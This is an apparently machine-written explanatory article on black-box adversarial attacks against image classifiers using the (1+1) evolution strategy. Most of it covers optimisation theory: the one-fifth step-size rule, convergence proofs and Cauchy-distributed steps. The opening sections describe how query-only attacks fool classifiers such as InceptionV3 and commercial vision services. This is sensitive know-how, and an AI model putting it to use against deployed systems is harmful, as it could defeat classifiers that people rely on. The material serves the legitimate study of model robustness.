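# Evolution strategies for adversarial attacks: the one-fifth rule and Cauchy sampling

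## Attacking a classifier through its outputs alone

An evolution strategy searches for good values of many variables using only a score for each candidate. The smallest version, the (1+1) evolution strategy or (1+1)-ES, dates from the 1960s. It adds a random step to one point, the parent, to make one offspring, and keeps the better of the two. Every random step is scaled by a single number, the step size, which grows after a success and shrinks after a failure. The steps normally come from a Gaussian distribution, but one variant draws each coordinate of the step from a Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian, so a step in many dimensions usually contains a few very large moves and many small ones.

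Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, used this variant and other search methods to attack image classifiers. The attack needs no knowledge of the classifier's internals. It submits a slightly altered image, reads the output, and alters the image again, repeating until the classifier gets the image wrong or the query limit is reached.

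### What a classifier returns

An image classifier takes in a list of $d$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the standard input of a network called InceptionV3 that recurs in these experiments, comes to 268,203 numbers. For each of $K$ possible labels the network computes a raw score, the logit. On ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the results, $K$ is 1,000. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

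$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted label is "cat" because it has the highest score.

The probabilities contain less information than the logits, and the label contains less still. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and the label is "cat" whether its probability is 0.84 or 0.51. A web service may return the logits, the probabilities or only the label, so how much an attacker learns depends on the service.

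An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the earliest known adversarial attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by studies of spam filters in 2004, well before researchers showed that deep networks for images have the same weakness. In an image, the change may be too small for a person to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, call targeted attacks strictly harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

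### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its true label, $f$ for the function that computes the logits, and $\tau$ (tau) for the change that the attacker adds. Meunier and colleagues start from the usual statement of the untargeted problem:

$$\max_{\|\tau\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\tau), y)$$

The norm $\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single number in the image, and $\epsilon$ is the cap on it. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, each pixel value can change by at most about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and all of them can change by that much at once. The permitted images therefore fill a $d$-dimensional box centred on the original, with sides of length $2\epsilon$.

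$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier does on the true label. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true label's probability. For the cat above, the loss is 0.17, and it rises to 1.20 if the attack lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.30. For a targeted attack with target label $y_t$, the attacker instead maximises $-L(f(x+\tau), y_t)$, which means raising the probability of $y_t$.

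The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a proxy for that goal. The classifier must be right while the true label's probability is above one half, and it must be wrong once that probability falls below $1/K$, because some other label then has a higher probability. With 1,000 labels, the classifier may be right or wrong at any loss between 0.69 and 6.91. The attacker therefore doesn't need to find the maximum loss. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, ran their 2017 attack on each image only until it produced an adversarial example or reached the query limit.

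How an attacker raises the loss depends on what they know about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network and can use backpropagation to compute the slope of the loss with respect to all $d$ pixel values in a single backward pass. The fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel value by epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back into the box whenever it leaves. Few real attackers know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

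A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and can at most query it, that is, submit inputs and read the outputs. According to NIST, deep networks are vulnerable even to these attackers, whether the model returns confidence scores or only a label.

Definitions of a black-box attack differ in which outputs the attacker can see. Meunier and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the logits and describe this as a realistic setting. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues had allowed only probabilities, not logits, in their black-box setting. The commercial service they attacked, Google Cloud Vision, returned even less information, giving at most ten classes and scores that had no published meaning. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) separates three restricted settings, in which the attacker has few queries, sees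 only part of the output, or sees only the label.

The (1+1)-ES can use probabilities in place of logits, because the cross-entropy can be computed from the probabilities alone. The method only compares loss values, so it would accept exactly the same steps if it minimized the true label's probability instead. If the classifier returns only a label, however, all correctly classified images have the same score, and the method has no basis for choosing between them.

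### Three routes, and the price of a query

Black-box attackers have three main routes to an adversarial example.

- **Transfer.** The attacker trains or borrows a substitute network for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the resulting image also fools the real target.
- **Gradient estimation.** The attacker uses queries to estimate the slope that a white-box attacker could compute, then climbs it with a method such as PGD.
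- **Direct search.** The attacker proposes a change, queries the classifier, keeps the change if the score improves, and never tries to work out a slope. The (1+1)-ES belongs here.

Recent papers often group the last two together. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) contrasts transfer with "query-based" attacks, which include both ZOO, which estimates gradients, and Square Attack, a direct search that makes random square-shaped changes. *RobustBlack* (2024) makes the same distinction and adds that query-based attacks generally succeed more often than transfer. A transferred image may fail on the real target, and building a substitute takes extra work.

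Gradient estimation works more reliably but can require a very large number of queries. The standard method, finite differences, raises and then lowers one pixel value, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two values. At InceptionV3's input size, two queries per value add up to 536,406 for one complete gradient, and an attack needs many gradients. ZOO reduces this number, but Ilyas and colleagues estimate that such methods still need millions of queries for one ImageNet image. They instead add Gaussian noise to the whole image many times and average the noise patterns, weighting each by the resulting loss. This gives a rough gradient from far fewer queries. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random target label for each and epsilon at 0.05, their attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and used 24,780 queries on average.

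These papers count queries rather than seconds because commercial services are slow to answer and limit the rate of requests. The time an attack takes also reflects the attacker's hardware more than the method, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. Optimisation researchers had already settled on the same unit for problems where only the function's values are available. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, defines search cost as the number of function evaluations and insists that any measure of performance consider it together with the quality of the result. Attack papers should therefore report the average or median number of queries alongside the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors within a fixed query budget. Either number alone can mislead. For example, an attack that gives up on every hard image will appear to need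 few queries.

### Separable functions and rotated axes

Whether a direct search can succeed with few queries depends largely on how the variables interact. A function is separable if the best value of each variable is the same whatever values the others have. Optimising all $d$ variables then takes only $d$ one-dimensional searches, which is far easier than one search in $d$ dimensions. As Auger, Hansen and colleagues (2010) point out in *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms*, any sum of one-variable functions is separable. A function can also be fully separable without being such a sum. Komarnicki, Przewozniczek and colleagues (2022) give the example of Ackley's function, a common test problem, in *Incremental Recursive Ranking Grouping for Large Scale Global Optimization*.

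The table has three functions of two variables, $a$ and $b$, each with its minimum of 0 at the origin. The search starts at $a = b = 10$, finds the best $a$ with $b$ fixed, then the best $b$ with the new $a$ fixed, and stops.

| Function | Kind | Best $a$ for a fixed $b$ | Value at the start | Value after both searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2 + 100b^2$ | separable | $0$ | 10,100 | 0 |
| $a^2 + b^2 + 0.2ab$ | partially separable | $-0.1b$ | 220 | 0.99 |
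| $50.5a^2 + 50.5b^2 - 99ab$ | non-separable | $0.98b$ | 200 | 190 |

The variables in the second function interact so weakly that treating them as independent does almost no harm. Here, "partially separable" loosely means that some variables, or groups of variables, can be improved largely independently of the rest. *A Composite Decomposition Method for Large-Scale Global Optimization* (2024) uses the term more strictly, only for functions whose variables fall into groups that don't interact with each other, though variables within a group may interact. Such a function needs at least three variables, for example $a^2$ plus a non-separable function of $b$ and $c$.

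The third function is the first one with its axes turned by 45 degrees, which we get by replacing $a$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b$ with $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$ and multiplying out. The landscape is the same long, narrow valley, but it now runs diagonally instead of along an axis, so a search that moves one variable at a time hits the valley wall almost at once. Each further one-variable search removes only about 4% of what is left, so matching the 0.99 of the second function would take about 130 more searches.

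The round bowl $a^2 + b^2$ stays separable however it is rotated, but whether an elongated function is separable depends on the choice of axes. A method that exploits separability therefore relies on the axes being the right ones.

Auger and colleagues tested several optimisers on stretched bowl-shaped functions in 20 dimensions, with and without a random rotation. Particle swarm optimisation, which calculates each coordinate separately, did well only if the function was separable or nearly round. After rotation, it fell far behind every other method once the curvature in the steepest direction was more than 1,000 times that in the flattest. Designers of optimisation contests have since routinely rotated their test problems. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010-2024)* (2026) links this change to the decline of coordinate-dependent methods in one long-running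 series after 2014. This is a correlation, and other things changed in those years, but it is consistent with the controlled comparison.

### CMA-ES as the yardstick

In the same tests, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) gave virtually the same results with and without rotation. It is one of the most widely used optimisers for problems of this kind, and simpler evolution strategies are often compared with it. In each round it samples a population of points from a Gaussian cloud, ranks them by score, and moves the centre of the cloud towards the better ones. It also adjusts the cloud's overall size and, through the covariance matrix, its shape, so that the cloud gradually stretches along directions that have led to better scores, such as the length of a diagonal valley.

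The matrix that describes this shape has $(d^2+d)/2$ free entries, about 36 billion for a full-size InceptionV3 image, and the number of evaluations needed to learn them all grows roughly with $d^2$. Ros and Hansen (2008), in *A Simple Modification in CMA-ES Achieving Linear Time and Space Complexity*, therefore kept only the matrix's diagonal. Their diagonal CMA-ES, called sep-CMA-ES, learns just $d$ numbers, one scale per coordinate, and can learn them faster, but the cloud can stretch only along the coordinate axes. This version clearly beat the full one on essentially separable functions. In more than 100 dimensions, it also needed fewer evaluations on the Rosenbrock function, a standard non-separable test with a curved valley, so faster adaptation can outweigh the diagonal model's false assumption of separability. In their current overview of the family, *The Modular CMA-ES*, de Nobel,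 Vermetten and colleagues (2026) recommend the full matrix for elongated, non-separable problems but warn that it can become very wasteful of samples when $d$ is large.

The diagonal version can also help explain why another method beats full CMA-ES. Ros and Hansen suggest running the diagonal version on the same problem. If it does as well as the other method, exploiting separability is enough to explain the advantage. The result needs a deeper explanation only if the other method beats both versions.

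The (1+1)-ES with Cauchy steps is an obvious candidate for such a test. It adapts only its step size, not the shape of its search distribution, but because it draws each coordinate separately, its rare long moves tend to run along the axes. Meunier and colleagues give the standard reason for using it, which is that long steps in some directions and very moderate ones in others make sense when the problem is at least partly separable. It is far from obvious that a classifier's loss is. The box of permitted changes lines up with the pixel axes, since the cap applies to each value separately, but the network combines neighbouring pixels from its first layer onward. When does such a simple, heavy-tailed search do well, and is attacking a classifier one of those cases?

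## How the (1+1) evolution strategy adjusts its step size

In the (1+1)-ES, steps that are too long overshoot and almost always fail. Steps that are too short succeed about half the time on a smooth function, but each success gains very little. The one-fifth rule is meant to keep the step size between these extremes by adjusting it after each success or failure.

### One round of the algorithm

The method minimises a function $f$ of $d$ variables, so an attacker who wants a high loss runs it on minus the loss. Between rounds it stores the parent $m$, the value $f(m)$ and the step size $\sigma$ (sigma). A round goes as follows:

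1. Draw $X$, a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Compute the offspring $m' = m + \sigma X$.
3. Evaluate $f(m')$. This is the only evaluation of the round, because $f(m)$ is already in memory.
4. If $f(m') \le f(m)$, move the parent to $m'$ and double $\sigma$. Otherwise leave the parent where it is and multiply $\sigma$ by $2^{-1/4}$, about 0.84.

A tie counts as a success, so if the classifier returned only a label, the step size would double every round until a step changed that label.

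One success cancels exactly four failures, since $2 \times (2^{-1/4})^4 = 1$. Let $p$ be the success probability, the chance that a step yields a point no worse than the parent. In an average round, successes raise $\log \sigma$ by $p \log 2$ and failures lower it by $(1-p)(\log 2)/4$. The two balance when

$$p \log 2 = \frac{(1-p)\log 2}{4}, \quad\text{so}\quad 4p = 1-p \quad\text{and}\quad p = \tfrac{1}{5}.$$

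If more than one try in five succeeds, the strategy lengthens its steps, which usually lowers the success rate. If fewer succeed, it shortens them, which usually raises the rate again.

Any factor $\gamma > 1$ can replace the factor of 2. In *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions*, Auger and Hansen (2013) multiply the step size by $\gamma$ after a success and by $\gamma^{-1/q}$ after a failure. Increases and decreases then balance at a success rate of $1/(q+1)$, so $q = 4$ gives one fifth for every $\gamma$.

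### Six rounds by hand

As an example, we minimize $f(a,b) = a^2 + 4b^2$, whose minimum is 0 at the origin. The search starts at $(3, 2)$, where $f = 25$, with $\sigma = 1$. The draws in the third column are plausible Gaussian values, rounded to simplify the arithmetic.

| Round | $\sigma$ | Draw $X$ | Offspring | $f$ there | Result | New $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | (−0.8, −0.5) | (2.20, 1.50) | 13.84 | success | 2.00 |
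| 2 | 2.00 | (0.4, −1.1) | (3.00, −0.70) | 10.96 | success | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | (−1.2, 0.6) | (−1.80, 1.70) | 14.80 | failure | 3.36 |
| 4 | 3.36 | (0.3, 0.9) | (4.01, 2.33) | 37.74 | failure | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2.83 | (−0.5, −0.7) | (1.59, −2.68) | 31.24 | failure | 2.38 |
| 6 | 2.38 | (−0.9, 0.2) | (0.86, −0.22) | 0.94 | success | 4.76 |

Round 2 moved $a$ the wrong way, from 2.2 back to 3, but the step still succeeded because the improvement in $b$ outweighed the damage. In round 3, $a$ improved but $b$ got worse by more, so the step failed. The method accepts or rejects a step as a whole, so it can't keep the improvement in one variable and discard the change in the other.

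After round 6 the parent is within 0.9 of the minimum, but the step size $\sigma$ is 4.76, so only about 1% of steps would land on a better point. About eleven failures in a row would bring $\sigma$ down to 0.7, where roughly one step in five would succeed. The rule's adjustments therefore always lag behind the search, and after a lucky success near the minimum, it can take a dozen evaluations to reduce the step size enough.

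### The best rate on a round bowl

The usual test case for how much progress the method can make with the optimal step size is the sphere function, $f(x) = \|x\|^2$, whose value is the squared distance to the optimum. *Local Convergence Rates of Simple Evolutionary Algorithms with Cauchy Mutations* (Rudolph, 1998) gives a short derivation of this progress for large $d$.

Let $R$ be the parent's distance from the optimum and write the step size as $\sigma = sR/d$, where $s$ is a number still to choose. The offspring's squared distance is

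$$\|m + \sigma X\|^2 = R^2 + 2\sigma\, m \cdot X + \sigma^2 \|X\|^2.$$

The product $m \cdot X$ has the same distribution as $R$ times a single standard Gaussian number $Z$. In many dimensions $\|X\|^2$ is very close to $d$. Dividing by $R^2$ shows that the squared distance changes by a fraction of about $(2sZ + s^2)/d$. The second term is always positive, because most of a random step goes sideways, and a sideways step leads away from the centre. The offspring is better only if $Z < -s/2$, which happens with probability $\Phi(-s/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A failure leaves the parent in place, so the average reduction per evaluation is $g(s)/d$, with

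$$g(s) = 2s\,\varphi(s/2) - s^2\,\Phi(-s/2)$$

and $\varphi$ the Gaussian density. The maximum is 0.405, at $s = 1.224$. At the best step size, then, each evaluation multiplies the squared distance by about $1 - 0.405/d$ on average. Rudolph's exact calculation for three dimensions gives a factor of 0.870, and the formula for large $d$ gives 0.865, so the approximation is good even there.

Reducing the squared distance tenfold takes $d \ln(10)/0.405$ evaluations, or about $5.7d$. That is about 15,000 for a colour image of 30 by 30 pixels ($d = 2{,}700$) and about 1.5 million for a full-size InceptionV3 image ($d = 268{,}203$). For the InceptionV3 image, the best step length is about 0.24% of the remaining distance. Reducing the distance itself tenfold takes twice as many evaluations.

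These figures assume that $\sigma$ is ideal at every step. Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex*, ran the method with the one-fifth rule on the sphere and found that the logarithm of the distance fell by roughly $0.1/d$ per evaluation, compared with the ideal $0.2/d$. In practice the rule therefore needs about twice the ideal number of evaluations.

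With Gaussian steps, the logarithm of the distance to a given point falls by at most $1/d$ per evaluation on average for any objective function, so changing the function would not remove the dependence on $d$. Morinaga and colleagues use this result to prove their lower bound. At that rate, reducing the distance to the optimum tenfold on a full-size image would take at least about 600,000 evaluations. An attack can succeed with far fewer because it stops at the first wrong label.

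### Where one fifth comes from

The best step size on the sphere has a success probability of $\Phi(-0.612)$, about 0.27. Auger and Hansen explain that one fifth is a compromise between this value and the best success probability on a second model, the corridor function. In this model, $f(x) = x_1$ as long as every other coordinate stays between two walls at $-b$ and $b$, and $f$ is infinite outside them. The search has to move along one axis without hitting a wall in any of the other $d-1$ directions.

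In the corridor, the success probability at the best step size is about 0.18. If the parent is equally likely to be anywhere between the walls and $\sigma$ is small compared with $b$, each of the $d-1$ coordinates across the corridor crosses a wall with probability of about $\sigma/(b\sqrt{2\pi})$. The chance that none of them does is about $e^{-u}$, where $u = (d-1)\sigma/(b\sqrt{2\pi})$. Progress per try is proportional to the step size times this chance, and therefore to $u e^{-u}$, which is largest at $u = 1$. Half of all steps go the right way along the corridor, so the success probability at the best step size is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1}$.

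By the same formulas, the compromise of aiming for a one-fifth success rate loses about 7% of the best possible speed on the sphere and less than 1% in the corridor. Aiming for 0.27 would lose about 10% in the corridor, and aiming for 0.18 would lose about 11% on the sphere. Two idealised functions are weak evidence for a universal constant, but since the loss is small on both, the exact target probably matters less than having one of about the right size.

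Three groups arrived at the method independently. Schumer and Steiglitz published it in 1968 as step-size adaptive random search, Devroye in 1972 as the compound random search, and Rechenberg in 1973 as the (1+1)-ES with the one-fifth success rule. The rule has several versions. In one, which Jägersküpper later analysed, the step size $\sigma$ stays constant for a number of rounds and then changes according to the share of successes in that period. Glasmachers credits Kern and colleagues (2004) with the simpler version that updates $\sigma$ after every round (*Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*, 2017).

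The idea has also spread beyond continuous problems. Doerr and Doerr (2018), in *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization*, survey similar rules for searching over bit strings and class them as success-based control. They contrast these rules with schedules that change a parameter according to elapsed time, such as the cooling schedule of simulated annealing. The user has to specify such a schedule beforehand, which requires a good understanding of the problem, whereas a success-based rule finds a suitable value during the run.

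### Growth on a slope, and the price of damping

The rule behaves most simply on a linear function, an even slope with no minimum. A step there either has a downhill component or an uphill one, and if the distribution of steps is symmetric, each has a probability of one half whatever the step size. (This is just as true of Cauchy steps.) On average, $\log_2 \sigma$ changes per evaluation by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{8}.$$

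The step size therefore grows by a geometric mean factor of $2^{3/8}$ (about 1.30) per evaluation, or $2^{7.5}$ (about 180) over 20 evaluations. Individual runs vary a lot, and one standard deviation either side of this mean covers 20-evaluation growth from about 26-fold to about 1,260-fold.

A smooth function is nearly linear over small enough steps, except where its gradient is zero, so a step size that is far too small grows quickly. If it starts a million times too small, it needs about 53 evaluations to recover. Recovery from a step size that is too large is slower because each failure reduces it by only 16%. A step size that starts a million times too large needs 80 failures. Auger and Hansen show a run on a 20-dimensional sphere that starts with $\sigma = 10^{-6}$. After a short adaptation period, the distance to the optimum and the step size both fall along straight lines on a logarithmic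 scale.

Doubling is a violent adjustment, however. On the sphere, twice the best step size loses about 35% of the expected progress, and half the best step size loses about 20%. A common alternative damps the update by $\sqrt{d+1}$:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{S - 1/5}{\sqrt{d+1}}\right), \qquad S = 1 \text{ after a success and } 0 \text{ after a failure}.$$

Only the size of the adjustments is different. They still balance at a success rate of one fifth, because a success adds $0.8/\sqrt{d+1}$ to $\ln\sigma$ and a failure subtracts a quarter of that.

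| Update | Factor after a success | Factor after a failure | Evaluations for 180-fold growth on a slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, any $d$ | 2 | 0.841 | 20 |
| Damped, $d = 2{,}700$ | 1.015 | 0.996 | about 900 |
| Damped, $d = 268{,}203$ | 1.0015 | 0.9996 | about 9,000 |

Damping makes the step size steadier once it is about right, but slower to correct when it is wrong. In a run of 1.5 million evaluations, spending 9,000 on the correction hardly matters. In a run of a few thousand, a damped search with a badly chosen initial step size might never recover. The user therefore has to set the initial step size well, which is hardly necessary with doubling.

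Morinaga and colleagues compared three strengths of damping in up to 10,000 dimensions, with success factors of $e$, $e^{1/\sqrt{d}}$ and $e^{1/d}$. The second is close to the damped update above. The step size needs $d$ times as many rounds to change by a given amount with the third factor as with the first, yet the long-run convergence rates differed by less than a factor of 2. Their analysis also indicates that adjustments much smaller than $1/d$ slow the whole search. The step size must stay in proportion to the remaining distance for the search to keep making progress, so the distance can't shrink faster than the step size.

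### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Every theorem in this part assumes Gaussian steps. Most concern linear convergence, in which the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per evaluation in the long run, giving a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This requires adapting the step size. Auger and Hansen (2013) point out in *Linear Convergence of Comparison-Based Step-Size Adaptive Randomized Search* that convergence is slower than linear with a constant step size. On the sphere, this is because once the parent is much closer to the optimum than one step length, the offspring must land in a small ball around the optimum to improve on the parent, and each halving of the distance makes that $2^d$ times less likely (1,024 times in ten dimensions).

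For the one-fifth rule, Auger and Hansen proved linear convergence with probability one, from any starting point and any initial step size. Their theorem covers functions that look the same at every magnification around the optimum $x^*$. Formally, for some degree $\alpha > 0$ and every $\rho > 0$,

$$f(x^* + \rho x) = \rho^\alpha f(x^* + x).$$

The sphere and all other bowl-shaped quadratics have this property with $\alpha = 2$. The theorem also requires $f$ to be continuously differentiable and to satisfy some milder technical conditions. It then also holds for every strictly increasing transformation of $f$, even one with jumps, because the method only compares function values.

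There is also a condition on the update factors, namely

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\gamma^{-\alpha} + \gamma^{\alpha/q}\right) < 1.$$

The left-hand side is the expected value of (old step size / new step size)$^\alpha$ on a linear function, so the condition means that the step size must grow there. With doubling, $q = 4$ and $\alpha = 2$, the expected value is 0.83, so the theorem applies. Some other adaptive strategies don't meet the condition because they fail to enlarge their steps on a linear function.

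The proof follows the ratio $(m - x^*)/\sigma$, the parent's position measured in step sizes. Because the function looks the same at every magnification, the next value of this ratio depends only on its present value and the new random draw. This makes it a Markov chain, and Auger and Hansen show that it settles into a stable distribution. From then on, the distance and the step size have to shrink at the same rate, which is

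$$\mathrm{CR} = -\ln\gamma\left(\frac{q+1}{q}P - \frac{1}{q}\right),$$

where $P$ is the long-run success probability. The parent never gets worse, and from this they deduce that CR is positive.

A positive CR requires $P < 1/(q+1)$, so a search that is converging under the one-fifth rule succeeds less than one time in five. The step size has to shrink along with the distance, which requires more than four failures for every success. In high dimensions, $P$ is only slightly below one fifth. At the measured sphere rate of $0.1/d$ with $d = 2{,}700$, $P$ would be 0.19996 with doubling and about 0.198 with the damped update.

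The formula doesn't show how CR depends on $d$ or on the shape of the function, because $P$ is unknown. Other proofs have established these dependences, first for the sphere and some quadratics. Jägersküpper's results from 2003 to 2006 give a rate of order $1/d$ with overwhelming probability. Glasmachers notes that this means the probability approaches one as $d$ grows, with no concrete figure for any given $d$. Akimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces*, resolved this for the sphere by bounding the expected number of evaluations, which grows in proportion to $d$ times the logarithm of the required reduction in distance. Their proof tracks a potential function that combines the distance with a penalty for a badly adapted step size, because the distance alone can stay the same while the step size recovers.

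Morinaga and colleagues extended the analysis to all convex quadratics in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021). The guaranteed rate is of order $L/\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $L$ is the curvature in the flattest direction and $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures over all $d$ principal directions. Suppose a function has 10,000 variables and its steepest direction is 1,000 times as curved as its flattest. If one direction is steep and all others are flat, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/L$ is 10,999. If one is flat and all others are steep, it is about 10 million, so the guaranteed rate is about 900 times lower. Morinaga and colleagues consider the first case promising for problems where only a few of many variables matter. Gaussian steps favour no axis, so rotating the function does not change these results.

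In 2022, Morinaga and colleagues extended the analysis from quadratics to functions whose curvature lies between $L$ and $U$ in every direction (strongly convex functions with Lipschitz-continuous gradients). The guaranteed rate for these functions is of order $L/(dU)$. The function needs this shape only around the global optimum, where its value is at or below some fixed level, because once the parent is below that level, the search can never accept a point above it.

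This theorem's result for large $d$ requires a target success probability between about 0.212 and one half. The usual target of one fifth falls just outside that range, as the paper acknowledges. Multiplying $\sigma$ by $2^{-1/3}$ after a failure would give a target of one quarter, which is within the range. The limit probably comes from the proof technique, since the paper's experiments used one fifth. They covered three families of quadratics, with up to 10,000 variables and curvature ratios of up to a million, and the measured rate was never below $0.1\,L/\mathrm{Tr}(H)$.

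All these results concern functions with a single minimum, or the region around the global minimum. Glasmachers studied much rougher functions, including discontinuous ones. He assumed only that the set of points at least as good as the starting point is bounded, that there are no plateaus, and that a regularity condition much weaker than differentiability holds. Under these assumptions, some subsequence of the parents converges to a critical point. "Global convergence" here means convergence from any starting point, not necessarily to the global optimum. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

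Glasmachers also proved that the search can converge, with positive probability, to a critical point that isn't an optimum, and that the step-size rule itself is the cause. The valley $f(a,b) = a + 3|b|$ shows how this happens. Its floor is a sharp crease along $b = 0$ that slopes down towards negative $a$. From a parent on the crease, a step succeeds only if it goes down the valley at least three times as far as it goes sideways, which is true of about 10% of directions. Shorter steps do no better, because the crease is equally sharp at every scale. At a 10% success rate, the step size shrinks by about 8% per evaluation. If that continues, the lengths of all future steps add up to a finite distance, and the search stalls even though the floor still slopes downhill.

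Convergence to a local minimum that isn't the global one can't be certain, because a Gaussian step has some chance of leaving any bounded region. In *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, Gissler (2026) studied a strategy that samples a population of offspring and moves to a weighted average of the best. He proved that it converges linearly to such a minimum with a probability as close to one as desired, provided that it starts close enough with a small enough step size. The proof assumes slow movement and heavy damping, and it doesn't cover the (1+1)-ES. For the (1+1)-ES, the proofs of linear convergence in Gissler's overview all concern functions with a single minimum.

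## What changes when steps are drawn from a Cauchy distribution

Switching the (1+1)-ES from Gaussian to Cauchy steps changes only the first line of the algorithm. The $d$ numbers in $X$ now come from the standard Cauchy density

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\pi(1+x^2)}.$$

The curve is a symmetric hump around 0, much like the Gaussian, but far from the centre it falls only as $1/x^2$.

To sample from it, draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

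$$X = \tan\!\left(\pi\left(u - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

Suppose a lamp one metre from a long straight wall is turned to a random angle. The position $X$ of the lit spot, measured in metres from the point on the wall nearest the lamp, has a Cauchy distribution. Most angles light a spot close by, but a beam almost parallel to the wall lands very far away. If $u$ is drawn uniformly from $(0, 1)$, then $X = \tan(\pi(u - 1/2))$, so $u = 0.75$ gives $X = 1$, 0.9 gives 3.1, 0.99 gives 32 and 0.999 gives 318.

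Dividing one standard Gaussian number by another, independent one gives a number with a standard Cauchy distribution. Yao, Liu and Lin (1999), in *Evolutionary Programming Made Faster*, use this to estimate how often Cauchy steps are longer than Gaussian ones. The division enlarges the first number whenever the second is between −1 and 1, which happens 68% of the time. The extreme values come from divisors close to zero.

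The chance that a Cauchy draw exceeds $c$ in absolute value is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(1/c)$, or about $0.64/c$ when $c$ is large. Draws that exceed $10c$ are therefore only about ten times as rare as draws that exceed $c$. The last column applies these probabilities to a step in 2,700 coordinates, the number in a 30-by-30-pixel colour image.

| Size exceeds | Gaussian probability | Cauchy probability | Expected Cauchy entries among 2,700 |
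|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1,350 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.20 | 553 |
| 10 | about $10^{-23}$ | 0.063 | 171 |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 0.0064 | 17 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.00064 | 1.7 |

### No mean or variance, but a usable scale

The average size of a draw is the integral of $|x|f(x)$ over the whole line. Cut off at $\pm M$, the integral equals $\frac{1}{\pi}\ln(1+M^2)$, which is 1.5 for $M = 10$, 2.9 for $M = 100$ and 4.4 for $M = 1{,}000$, and grows without limit. The positive and negative halves of the integral of $xf(x)$ are therefore both infinite and don't cancel to a definite value, so the distribution has no mean, although its median is 0. With $x^2$ in place of $|x|$, the cut-off integral grows in proportion to $M$, so the variance is infinite.

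Averaging Cauchy draws does not reduce their typical size, because the mean of 1,000 draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw. With Gaussian draws, the mean of 1,000 is typically about 32 times smaller than a single draw.

The (1+1)-ES only requires a way to make steps longer or shorter, and multiplying by $\sigma$ still provides one. It doesn't require the step distribution to have a mean or a variance. Half of all values of $\sigma X$ lie within $\sigma$ of zero for any $\sigma$. Yao and Liu (1997) point out in *Fast Evolution Strategies* that $\sigma$ is now the scale parameter of the Cauchy distribution rather than a standard deviation.

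With Cauchy steps, halving $\sigma$ roughly halves the chance that a coordinate moves by more than a large fixed distance. With Gaussian steps, halving $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a move beyond 10 from about $10^{-23}$ to less than $10^{-88}$. When the step size is small, a Cauchy search therefore still makes occasional long moves in single coordinates, while a Gaussian search is purely local.

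### One divisor or many

In more than one dimension, "Cauchy distribution" can mean two different things. Let $N_1, \dots, N_d$ and $S, S_1, \dots, S_d$ be independent standard Gaussian numbers. The two versions are

$$X_{\text{spherical}} = \left(\frac{N_1}{|S|}, \dots, \frac{N_d}{|S|}\right), \qquad X_{\text{coordinate-wise}} = \left(\frac{N_1}{|S_1|}, \dots, \frac{N_d}{|S_d|}\right).$$

Any single coordinate has the same standard Cauchy distribution under spherical and coordinate-wise sampling, which may be one reason people confuse the two. Spherical sampling uses the same divisor for all coordinates, so they become large together and the step is equally likely to point in any direction. In coordinate-wise sampling, each coordinate has its own divisor, so one can be enormous while its neighbours stay small. The 2019 attack used coordinate-wise sampling.

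Spherical sampling can also start by drawing a direction. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) describes the general method of scaling a Gaussian vector to length 1 and multiplying it by a separately drawn radius.

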